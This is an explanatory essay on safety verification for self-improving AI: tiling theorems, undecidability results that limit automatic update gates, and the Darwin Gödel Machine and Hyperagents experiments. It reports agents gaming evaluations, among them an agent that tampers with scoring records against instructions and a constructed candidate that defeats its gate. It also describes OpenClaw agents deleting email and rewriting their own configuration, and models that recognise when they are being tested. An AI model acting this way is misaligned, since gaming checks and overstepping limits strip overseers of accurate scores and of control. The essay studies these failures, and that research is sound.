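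Demski and colleagues gave the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an ordinary agent would want to turn itself into one that pays, while a UDT agent pays without changing itself.

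UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If only behaviour affects the payoff, a policy that involves self-modification can't beat one that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has made every later choice in advance and has no successor to trust.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so its choices can clash. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then presses again. It earns $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is red with probability *q*, green is worth 10(1 − *q*) and red is worth 5*q*. When *q* is above 2/3, it presses red, although it would do better by pressing green both times. It would then have a reason to change itself into UDT 1.1, so a tiling theorem has to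 assume there are no such conflicts.

The main theorem states that, under five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

- Each self-modification changes the response to one observation and can't trigger another self-modification.
- Forcing a later action is worth the same as taking it anyway.
- The agent's choices in different situations don't conflict.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, but not which action it will choose.
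- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available choice.

The proof compares forcing a later action with leaving the choice open. The forced action can't be worth more than the best one, and by the last assumption the agent expects its later self to do at least that well. The agent therefore trusts a choice it can't predict, without ever having to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

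Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also allows ties, so the agent may drop a safeguard that neither helps nor hurts by its own utility function.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed web note, claims to weaken that last assumption. If the agent misjudges its later choice by at most ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The note argues that, for a certain kind of learning agent, the average error falls to zero over time. The argument still requires assuming that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent, or using a substitute such as requiring the agent to explore.

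Even if the proof is correct, an average that falls to zero allows errors to continue for ever. An agent that errs only on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds, and its error rate keeps falling towards zero. That may be acceptable for choices it can reverse, but a single mistaken self-modification could be permanent. Demski and colleagues make the related argument that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never observes all the consequences.

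Demski is now working on trust between two different reasoners, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and asks when one should trust the other. If the work goes well, he expects it to produce useful advice for AI engineering. He has also begun to guess what that advice might be, so that researchers can try it on current systems.

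## What no automatic checker can decide

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own successor. A developer might therefore have a separate program check each proposed update and accept only the good ones, but no program can judge every possible update correctly, however fast its computer is. The reason is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

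### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A checker for the halting problem would take the text of any program and an input, and always report correctly which will happen. The Open Logic Project's textbook page *halting problem* gives the standard argument that no such checker exists.

Suppose a program, *H*, could correctly decide whether any program halts on a given input. A programmer could use it to build another program, *G*, which takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program halts when its input is its own text. *G* loops forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stops if *H* outputs "loops". When *G* runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong about *G* whichever result it outputs.

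Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. Programs that never halt are difficult to identify, because no amount of waiting rules out that they will halt later.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have a given property, if that property depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every patch whether it will ever delete the user's files, though a simple search can check whether its text contains the word *delete*.

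The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. We can assume a program that loops forever lacks the property, because otherwise we can use the opposite property. We then choose a program *d* that has the property. To find out whether program *T* halts on input *I*, we write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result, and then behaves like *d*. This program has the property exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Since nobody can build a checker for halting, nobody can build one for the property either.

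### Harm that depends on whether a program stops

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to dangerous AI. It considers a hypothetical function Harm(*R*, *D*) that determines whether program *R*, acting on data *D* about the world, will harm people. A containment system would block *R* if the answer is yes and let it run if not.

The proof then uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* in isolation from the outside world. If that computation finishes, HaltHarm does something that harms people. The isolated computation can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

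A checker might still be right whenever it answers, as long as it sometimes fails to answer. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, explained that in practice the operators wouldn't know whether such a checker was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI.

"Never write outside the repository" is an easier rule to check than "never leak the user's password". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that can read a program's code and run it for any length of time. If the rule forbids a certain action, the gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching, but it has no method that clears every safe program. If the rule is to keep a secret, it can't reliably confirm either compliance or violation. Suppose a program must publish the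 same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the gatekeeper can't tell whether it has ended or is only slow. The gatekeeper also can't reliably confirm compliance with, or violation of, a rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

Even a short, simple program can be hard to check. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to settle since the eighteenth century.

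### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

The gate of a self-improving system must compare two programs, the present agent *p* and a candidate *q*. Moser and colleagues use a very simple true score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate always reaches a decision, and it should accept *q* exactly when *q* scores higher than *p*.

Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate *q* contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

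1. It runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*), to find out whether the gate would accept *q* itself.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like *q* can refer to its own text.

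The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour and can take at least two values, one better than the other. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem nearly restates Rice's. Its advantage is that it supplies the update that defeats the gate. They see *q* as the formal counterpart of an agent that learns to exploit its evaluator, although the theorem doesn't show that a real agent would propose such an update.

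Even if the developer doesn't need a verdict on every candidate, no search procedure can find an improvement every time the list of proposals contains one. Moser and colleagues prove that this holds even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list. Their counterexample is a list whose first entry outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Every other entry is a copy of the present agent, *p*. If the search picks the first entry, that entry outputs 0 and is no better than *p*. If the search picks another entry or none, the first entry outputs 1, and the search has missed the only improvement.

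### Randomness, secrecy and memory

Real gates differ from this model in ways that might seem to help. A reward model may involve chance, its weights may be secret, and a reviewer may remember earlier proposals.

No gate that tosses coins and always finishes can keep its chance of error to at most 1 in 3 on every pair of programs. If one could, it would have only finitely many possible sequences of tosses for each pair, so a second program could simulate them all and accept if at least half led to acceptance. This second program would involve no chance and never be wrong, which the first theorem rules out. The result doesn't exclude a gate that is usually right about the updates it actually receives, which is what statistical gates aim for.

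Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because an agent that sees which proposals pass can learn to predict the gate. Giving the gate memory doesn't solve the problem either. In any given memory state, the gate is an ordinary decision program, so some candidate defeats it, though a different candidate may be needed when the memory changes.

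### What a time limit restores, and what it costs

The impossibility disappears if the gate only has to judge what programs do within a fixed time. Let the bounded score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate can then run the present agent for *T* steps, run each of a limited number of candidates for *T* steps, and accept the first that scores higher. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always finishes, never accepts a candidate that fails to raise the bounded score, and finds one that raises it if the list contains one. (The search also needs a time limit on generating each candidate.)

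The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps. It therefore runs out of time and scores 0. The limits don't have to be constants, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

A time limit alone is not enough for an agent that interacts with an environment, so Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions the gate can compute exactly. Even then, the number of histories the gate may have to consider grows quickly, reaching 10²⁰ with 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps.

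There is no general way to avoid such heavy computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about a program's first *T* steps must, for some program, take nearly as long as running those steps. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that safety is decidable for agents with limits on context, values and running time, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Every known method for such problems takes exponentially long in the worst case.

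### Three accepted updates that halve the true score

Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can evaluate the bounded score perfectly and still let the true score fall. Their proof uses a chain of updates that requires neither self-reference nor an adversary.

Suppose a coding agent has six bugs to fix, and the test harness stops each attempt after 10 minutes. The true score is the number of bugs the agent would fix given enough time, and the bounded score is the number it fixes within the time limit. The first agent, *p*₀, fixes all six bugs but takes 11 minutes on each. With each update, the agent becomes able to fix one more bug quickly but loses the ability to fix another.

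| Agent | Fixed in time | Fixed in 11 minutes | Never fixed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | none | 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*₂ | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*₃ | 1–3 | none | 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts all three updates by its own measure, because the bounded score rises from 0 to 3, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. A guarantee about each update therefore doesn't guarantee the whole run, even when the gate makes no mistakes.

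The example is artificial and shows only that such drift can happen. The damage is also limited when the time limit is the only fault in the measure. A bug fixed in time counts towards both scores, so the true score can never fall below the bounded one. This no longer holds if the tests sometimes pass broken code.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a larger time limit. A 12-minute test would give *p*₀ six points and *p*₃ three, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

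### Why a gate that demands proofs misses improvements

The Gödel machine accepts an update only with a proof that it is an improvement, so its check is sound but incomplete. Moser and colleagues show that any check of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that *q* scores higher than *p* requires proving that *q* succeeds and that *p* fails. Running *q* is enough to show that it succeeds, but *p* may fail because it runs forever, and no proof system can establish this for every program that does. If the check missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could list those as exceptions, and the check and the list together would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

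*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses a similar list of exceptions in its argument about proof searches that stop after a set number of attempts. Safety is Π₁ because it is a claim about every future step, while provability is Σ₁ because it is a claim that at least one proof exists. A "yes" from such a search is reliable, but a "no" may mean only that the search stopped too soon.

Knowing that the gate misses infinitely many improvements doesn't tell a developer how many useful updates would be lost. With Moser and colleagues' simple score, the gate loses updates only when nobody can prove that the present agent fails. If the present agent *p* visibly outputs 0, a record of the candidate *q* succeeding is sufficient proof, and every improvement on *p* has such a record. Requirements about what a program will never do can cause further losses, because the candidate's own good behaviour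 may be unprovable. Pérez-Acle adds that any sound set of rules that takes *n* bits to write down fails to cover some compliant program of roughly *n* bits, so the missed programs need not be enormous.

### Proofs about one system

None of these theorems rules out a proof that a particular system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system is correctly implemented, although no method could do this for arbitrary code.

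A proof about one system may exist and still be out of reach, and one of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations has since supported this point. A busy beaver is the most productive of all the very simple machines of a given size that eventually halt. At the time of their 2021 paper, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines would never halt but couldn't prove it. Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* reports that researchers settled the five-state case in 2024. That took decades, even though these machines are far simpler than any AI system, and the record six-state machine as of the 2021 paper ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

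Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. They think the restricted programs that formal verification can handle would be useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either.

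Franco and Gershenson point out that today's agents connect a language model to a computer that runs the code the model writes. They describe a "relay" agent that runs a given program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, asks the computer to run a dangerous one. For some choices of the first program, no algorithm can determine which inputs lead to the dangerous request, even though the agent is fixed and only a few lines long. So the problem can be undecidable for one particular agent. But the relay is dangerous because its computer will carry out the dangerous request. If the operating system always blocked that request, a developer wouldn't have to predict what the first program does.

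*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to systems that keep changing themselves. It concludes that no algorithm can certify once and for all that such a system will stay safe if its self-modification is unrestricted, though the system may be safe. This conclusion depends on the self-modification being unrestricted. Amin's tower of interpreters, for example, keeps its guarantee because a fixed checker restricts the changes.

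Pérez-Acle offers developers a more attainable aim than classifying every program. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it may treat the programs in between either way. For a self-improving agent, developers would decide which kinds of update it can't do without and look for a gate that handles those. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases come from adversarial design and are not typical. This is less reassuring for self-improvement, where the candidates are not random and an agent that keeps the proposals that pass will, over many rounds, search for the gate's mistakes.

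### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI and propose building one from proven parts instead. The developer begins with a finite set of models proven to have the desired property and operations proven to preserve it. Any system built from these in finitely many steps also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. If a self-improving agent starts with the property and every permitted update is one of the proven operations, it keeps the property after each update.

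The proof has to cover how the parts combine as well as the parts themselves. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For instance, one agent may be allowed only to write scripts to a shared folder, and another only to run the scripts it finds there. Neither can do much harm alone, but together they can write and run any script.

Melo and colleagues define the desired property with a judge function, a program that checks whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so if its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, one could in principle test all 2*ᴸ* inputs. For 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, that is roughly 10³⁰¹ tests. They also propose a filter, which takes less computation. It runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless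 one. As long as the model and the judge always halt, the filtered system never produces an output that the judge would reject.

The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent. Each call to the model finishes, but the agent may keep making calls forever, and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore want every agent to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. A counter outside the model can enforce this. They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running keeps rising until it exceeds any possible reward. That works only if the agent pursues the utility function, which is part of what the developer wanted to prove.

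Guaranteeing that a program halts is not enough to make its safety decidable. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs another program *T* on a fixed input *I* for *n* steps, and does harm if *T* halts within them. The outer program always finishes, but deciding whether any *n* leads to harm means deciding whether *T* ever halts on *I*, which is the halting problem. The developer has to limit the size of the inputs too, or check each output as it appears. Melo and colleagues also state that a decidable system may be misaligned, and that the same construction could produce a provably harmful one.

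A requirement to stop is also hard to reconcile with open-ended improvement. Even if a developer required each version of the agent to finish its work and hand over to the next, the series of versions would form a loop around the model, and the proof would have to cover that loop.

### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people can't fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he wrote that he knew of no proof or even rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, "even in principle, much less in practice". He and Mario Brcic collected theorems about the limits of AI in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021).

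Yampolskiy argues from the lack of a proof that AI can be controlled, which puts the burden of proof on those who promise control. That is reasonable when the stakes are high, but the lack of such a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against declaring the problem unsolvable before studying it in detail.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws on Yampolskiy to make a broader case. Haider defines complete control as predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every situation. One argument uses the command "Disobey this order", which no AI can obey without disobeying it. Some commands do contradict themselves in this way, but a developer can choose not to require obedience to them. Another argument is that no fixed code can capture human morality. This is a serious objection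 to a proof of alignment, but a weak one to a rule about which files an agent may write. Haider also relies on Löb's theorem and on Alfonseca and colleagues.

Safety doesn't require predicting everything a system will do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably, but a program can be unpredictable in most respects and still have a provable limit on its behavior. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't list its moves in advance, but a simple filter that blocks illegal moves would be enough to prove that such a program makes only legal ones. Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and putting the effort into monitoring, human oversight and other ways of reducing risk, with formal verification as a partial aid.

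Melo and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's work and accept the undecidability theorems. The disagreement is over whether an AI worth building has to be an arbitrary program, as Alfonseca and colleagues assume. The theorems apply in full if it does, but they do not rule out a proof if developers can restrict the AI to designs and outputs that a checker can handle and it still does the work people want.

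Melo and colleagues' filter can surround any model that halts, so the restriction may not have to weaken the model. The difficulty then moves to the judge function, which they take as given. A coding agent's outputs are programs, so a judge that must decide whether a patch will ever do harm runs into Rice's theorem again. If it rejects every patch it can't analyse, it may reject much of the agent's best work. How much it would reject depends in practice on the code and the checker, and we can't work it out from computability theory.

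### Gates that consult people

The theorems of Moser and colleagues apply only to fully automatic gates. They do not cover a gate that asks a person for a decision, because such a gate is not a computable procedure that always finishes. For this reason, Moser and colleagues recommend grounding some decisions outside the loop.

This exemption doesn't show that people judge updates well. If a program could reproduce a reviewer's decisions, the first theorem would apply to the reviewer too, and some update would fool them. A reviewer also can't settle Goldbach's conjecture by reading a patch that depends on it. But reviewers can notice that the score no longer measures what they wanted, which the gate in the six-bug example could not do, and they can send back any patch they don't understand. Both take time, and a reviewer who must approve hundreds of updates a day will probably come to rely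 on an automatic summary of each one. The program that writes the summaries then determines most of the decisions, and the theorems apply to it.

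## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with tests

The Gödel machine blocks many useful changes because it can't prove that they help. Working systems avoid this problem by trying a change and measuring the result. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program and is then scored on programming tasks.

### An archive of agents that edit themselves

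A run begins with one simple agent. It consists of a foundation model whose weights never change and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each of 80 iterations then produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
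2. A model reads logs of the parent's work on the benchmark and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests this child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is much less strict than the Gödel machine's proof requirement. A child can be kept even if it scores lower than its parent. The test score mainly affects how often the child will become a parent itself. Zhang and colleagues keep weak agents on purpose, because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents.

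On SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues in Python projects, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and a way to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose among them. Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made the next improvement harder.

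The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model used in the search, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The improvements carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 28.9%. The agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

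These scores are less precise than they look. To save money, the system tests a new agent on 10 SWE-bench tasks, then 50 more if it can edit code, and another 140 only if it is among the best. Even with 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents, and agents may also adapt to the particular tasks.

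### A perfect score without the work

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and limited network access. They monitored the code changes, and the archive let them trace each agent's ancestry. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the coding runs.

A separate experiment used the same method against a fault in the foundation model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out the results of a test it had never run. The experiment scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided this. One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by interfering with the records that the scoring program relied on, rather than fixing the fault. It had been instructed to leave those records alone. The best agent that worked on the fault itself scored 1.67.

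The proxy score reached its maximum while the true score did not, and nobody intended this. A system that picks parents by score would favour the cheating agent and pass its change on to its descendants. The agents could not see the scoring code in this experiment. They cheated more often when they could, which suggests that hiding the code helps but is not enough. Zhang and colleagues mention one possible remedy, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that no agent can modify.

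### Hyperagents, which edit the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the step that turns test logs into a proposal, because its designers wrote that step by hand and kept it fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta-agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta-agent's instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

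In the notation of Pu and colleagues, the system can now revise *U*, the function that changes how it learns. But it can't change the evaluator, the tasks, the foundation model or the number of iterations, and in the main experiments it can't change the rule for choosing parents either. The designers kept these fixed partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent a weight:

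weight = 1 / [(1 + *n*)(1 + e^(−10(*a* − *m*)))]

Here *a* is the agent's score, *n* is its number of working children and *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive. If *m* is 0.45, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.12. An agent that scores 0.30 and has no children gets 0.18, so it is more likely to be the next parent. Keeping weaker agents eligible helps the search escape dead ends, but a fault in an old agent can return at any time because the system never retires agents.

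Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported medians. In one task, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a human-built reviewing program. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent failed only because its answers were in the wrong format. In another task, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks scored lower on both, at 0.590 and 0.348, but neither difference was statistically significant.

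Zhang and colleagues also tested the more important question of whether the system got better at improving. They took hyperagents from these runs and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta-agent and let it produce 50 new task agents. The original meta-agent achieved a median gain of 0, while the evolved ones achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta-agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. Most of the benefit therefore came from the improvement procedure, which is good evidence of learning to learn.

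Zhang and colleagues accept that they have not shown that this learning produces unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The first task agent again scored 0 because of its output format, so part of what the meta-agents carried over may be skill at fixing formats. When both kinds of run continued for 200 iterations with the meta-agent free to change, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started afresh reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

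Some changes the meta-agents made to themselves look useful for safety. They kept records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, the paper-reviewing agent had come to accept 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta-agent added a check for lopsided answers, and accuracy rose to 63%. However, this kind of self-correction works only if the fault shows up in something the system measures.

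The experiments ran in containers with no general access to outside networks, and the agents never saw the final test tasks. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that hiding those tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the scores used during training. It also warns that such systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. The fixed evaluator gave no protection in Roesner and Kohno's experiment with poisoned tasks, because it scored agents on the tasks it received.

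In a further trial, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rewritten rules did somewhat better than random choice but not as well as the handwritten rule, although the differences were not significant. Keeping the rule fixed therefore seems to have sacrificed little performance so far.

### How little a clean test record proves

A benchmark score measures how much an agent can do, but for safety a developer needs to know how often it does something unacceptable. If a system fails with probability *p* on each task, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, that probability is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after *n* tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

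The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each agent on at most 200 tasks during a SWE-bench run. Even if an agent had no failures on 200 tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 15 failures in 1,000 jobs.

A 1% limit on total risk over 1,000 updates allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per update. If each successor does one job before the next update, setting 3/*n* equal to that risk gives *n* = 300,000, so each update needs 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the requirement rises to about 474,000 tests. If each successor does 100 jobs, each update needs 30 million tests without a failure.

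Even the lower figure comes to 300 million tests over the whole run, or about 570 years of computing time at one minute per test. Many computers can share the work, but someone still has to supply the tasks and a reliable way to judge each result. The 95% confidence also applies to each update separately, so a developer who relies on 1,000 such results needs a statistical correction.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same conditions as the system's real work. The tasks in a self-improvement loop usually don't meet this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine reuses the same tasks, and its proposal step also reads the benchmark's private tests, as the prompt reprinted in *Hyperagents* shows. The prompt asks for general improvements, not fixes for particular tasks, but the agents are descendants of those that did well on these tasks. Another 300,000 passes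 on the same tasks would add very little evidence about how the system would do on new tasks.

### Why a fixed test suite ages

Open-endedness further weakens the assumption about real conditions, because the system's products become less and less predictable while the test suite stays fixed. If, for example, each update moves 1% of the work the suite still covers to new kinds of task, the suite covers 37% of the work after 100 updates and 5% after 300. The agent may pass every test throughout, and the 3/*n* bound still holds for the old kinds of task, but those end up being a small part of the agent's work.

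Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a certificate that expires. An assessor estimates the expected harm of a future product from everything seen so far, and certifies the product if the estimate is at most a limit ε. Certification fails over time if the estimate for a later product exceeds ε. They define a similar failure for alignment and note that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. Their formulas therefore describe how a certificate could expire, but don't prove that it will.

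Today's self-improving agents are also probably not fully open-ended. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents optimize for a fixed benchmark score, and Hyperagents' performance levelled off. Sheth and colleagues reply that open-endedness is a matter of degree, and that agents with lasting memory already show weaker forms of some of the same risks. That seems right for test coverage, which can shrink long before a system meets the strict definition of open-endedness.

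The obvious remedy is to keep writing new tests. Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change with the system and attackers who probe the whole process as it runs. They also suggest limiting how much each product may differ from earlier ones, which would give assessors time to catch up but slow discovery.

### Whether safety has to come first

Researchers disagree about whether open-ended search can be both creative and controlled. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) attributes the difficulty to the designer's indirect influence. The designer wants an outcome such as beneficial intelligence, but can only guess which explicit incentives will lead the search to it. If the search creates agents that learn, those agents also acquire their own incentives. Biological evolution, for instance, rewarded survival and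 reproduction but produced people who want sugar and use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because people moved beyond the evolutionary incentive that produced them. They think it may even be desirable for agents to do the same. This conflicts with the usual aim of alignment research, which is to tie a system's goals closely to what its designers specify. It also does little to help anyone who wants a guarantee, because agents that abandon their original incentives could adopt worse ones.

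People can sometimes steer what evolution has already produced. Breeders, for example, produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecosystem and left the pest problem unsolved. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. One is to stop a search partway, restart it many times from the same point with different random choices, and measure how far the runs diverge. Another is to test whether a search can find everything on a list of desirable products without ever trying anything on a list of dangerous ones.

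Hughes and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that superhuman AI will need open-endedness because a system can't go beyond human knowledge just by training on more existing data. It must eventually create ideas and test them against evidence. They also think people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks, much as societies develop new norms and institutions to govern more capable members. For this to work, they want developers to guide the search towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from.

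Sheth and colleagues' opening statement calls for the safety work to be done "before further development", but in reply to critics they say they don't want to constrain development broadly. If the reply reflects their position, they could accept the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sandboxed experiment but object to releasing something like it into the world. They also favour using open-ended methods to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses. They therefore disagree with Hughes and colleagues less than the titles of the two papers suggest.

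Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose public registry of add-on skills reportedly grew to more than 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it has to. A developer who replaces a poor checker with a better one of the same speed gains safety without losing speed or novelty.

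Building safety methods into the search also has difficulties. A program that searches for failures will find more of them than random testing, so it is well worth using. But the tests it invents are not a random sample of real work, so passing them doesn't give a 3/*n* bound on failures in use. Sheth and colleagues also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. Every change to such an overseer changes the gate, so someone has to check that change too.

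### Safety loss in agents that change themselves

There is already some evidence that agents become less safe as they change. Sheth and colleagues recount two incidents with OpenClaw. In one, an agent had been told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when its software condensed a long working history to save space. It then began deleting the user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Two individual reports can't establish how common such failures are. In both cases, a test on the first day would probably have found nothing wrong.

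*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for such losses in agents that evolve through changes to their model, memory, tools or workflow, including agents built on leading models of the time. Without any attacker involved, some agents lost part of their safety training as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. An agent that remembers which actions got good results may repeat them where they are unsafe.

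Tests can miss even a large loss of safety if the agent recognises them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently during it, but a loop that selects agents by their test scores will favour any that do behave better when tested, even if nobody intended this.

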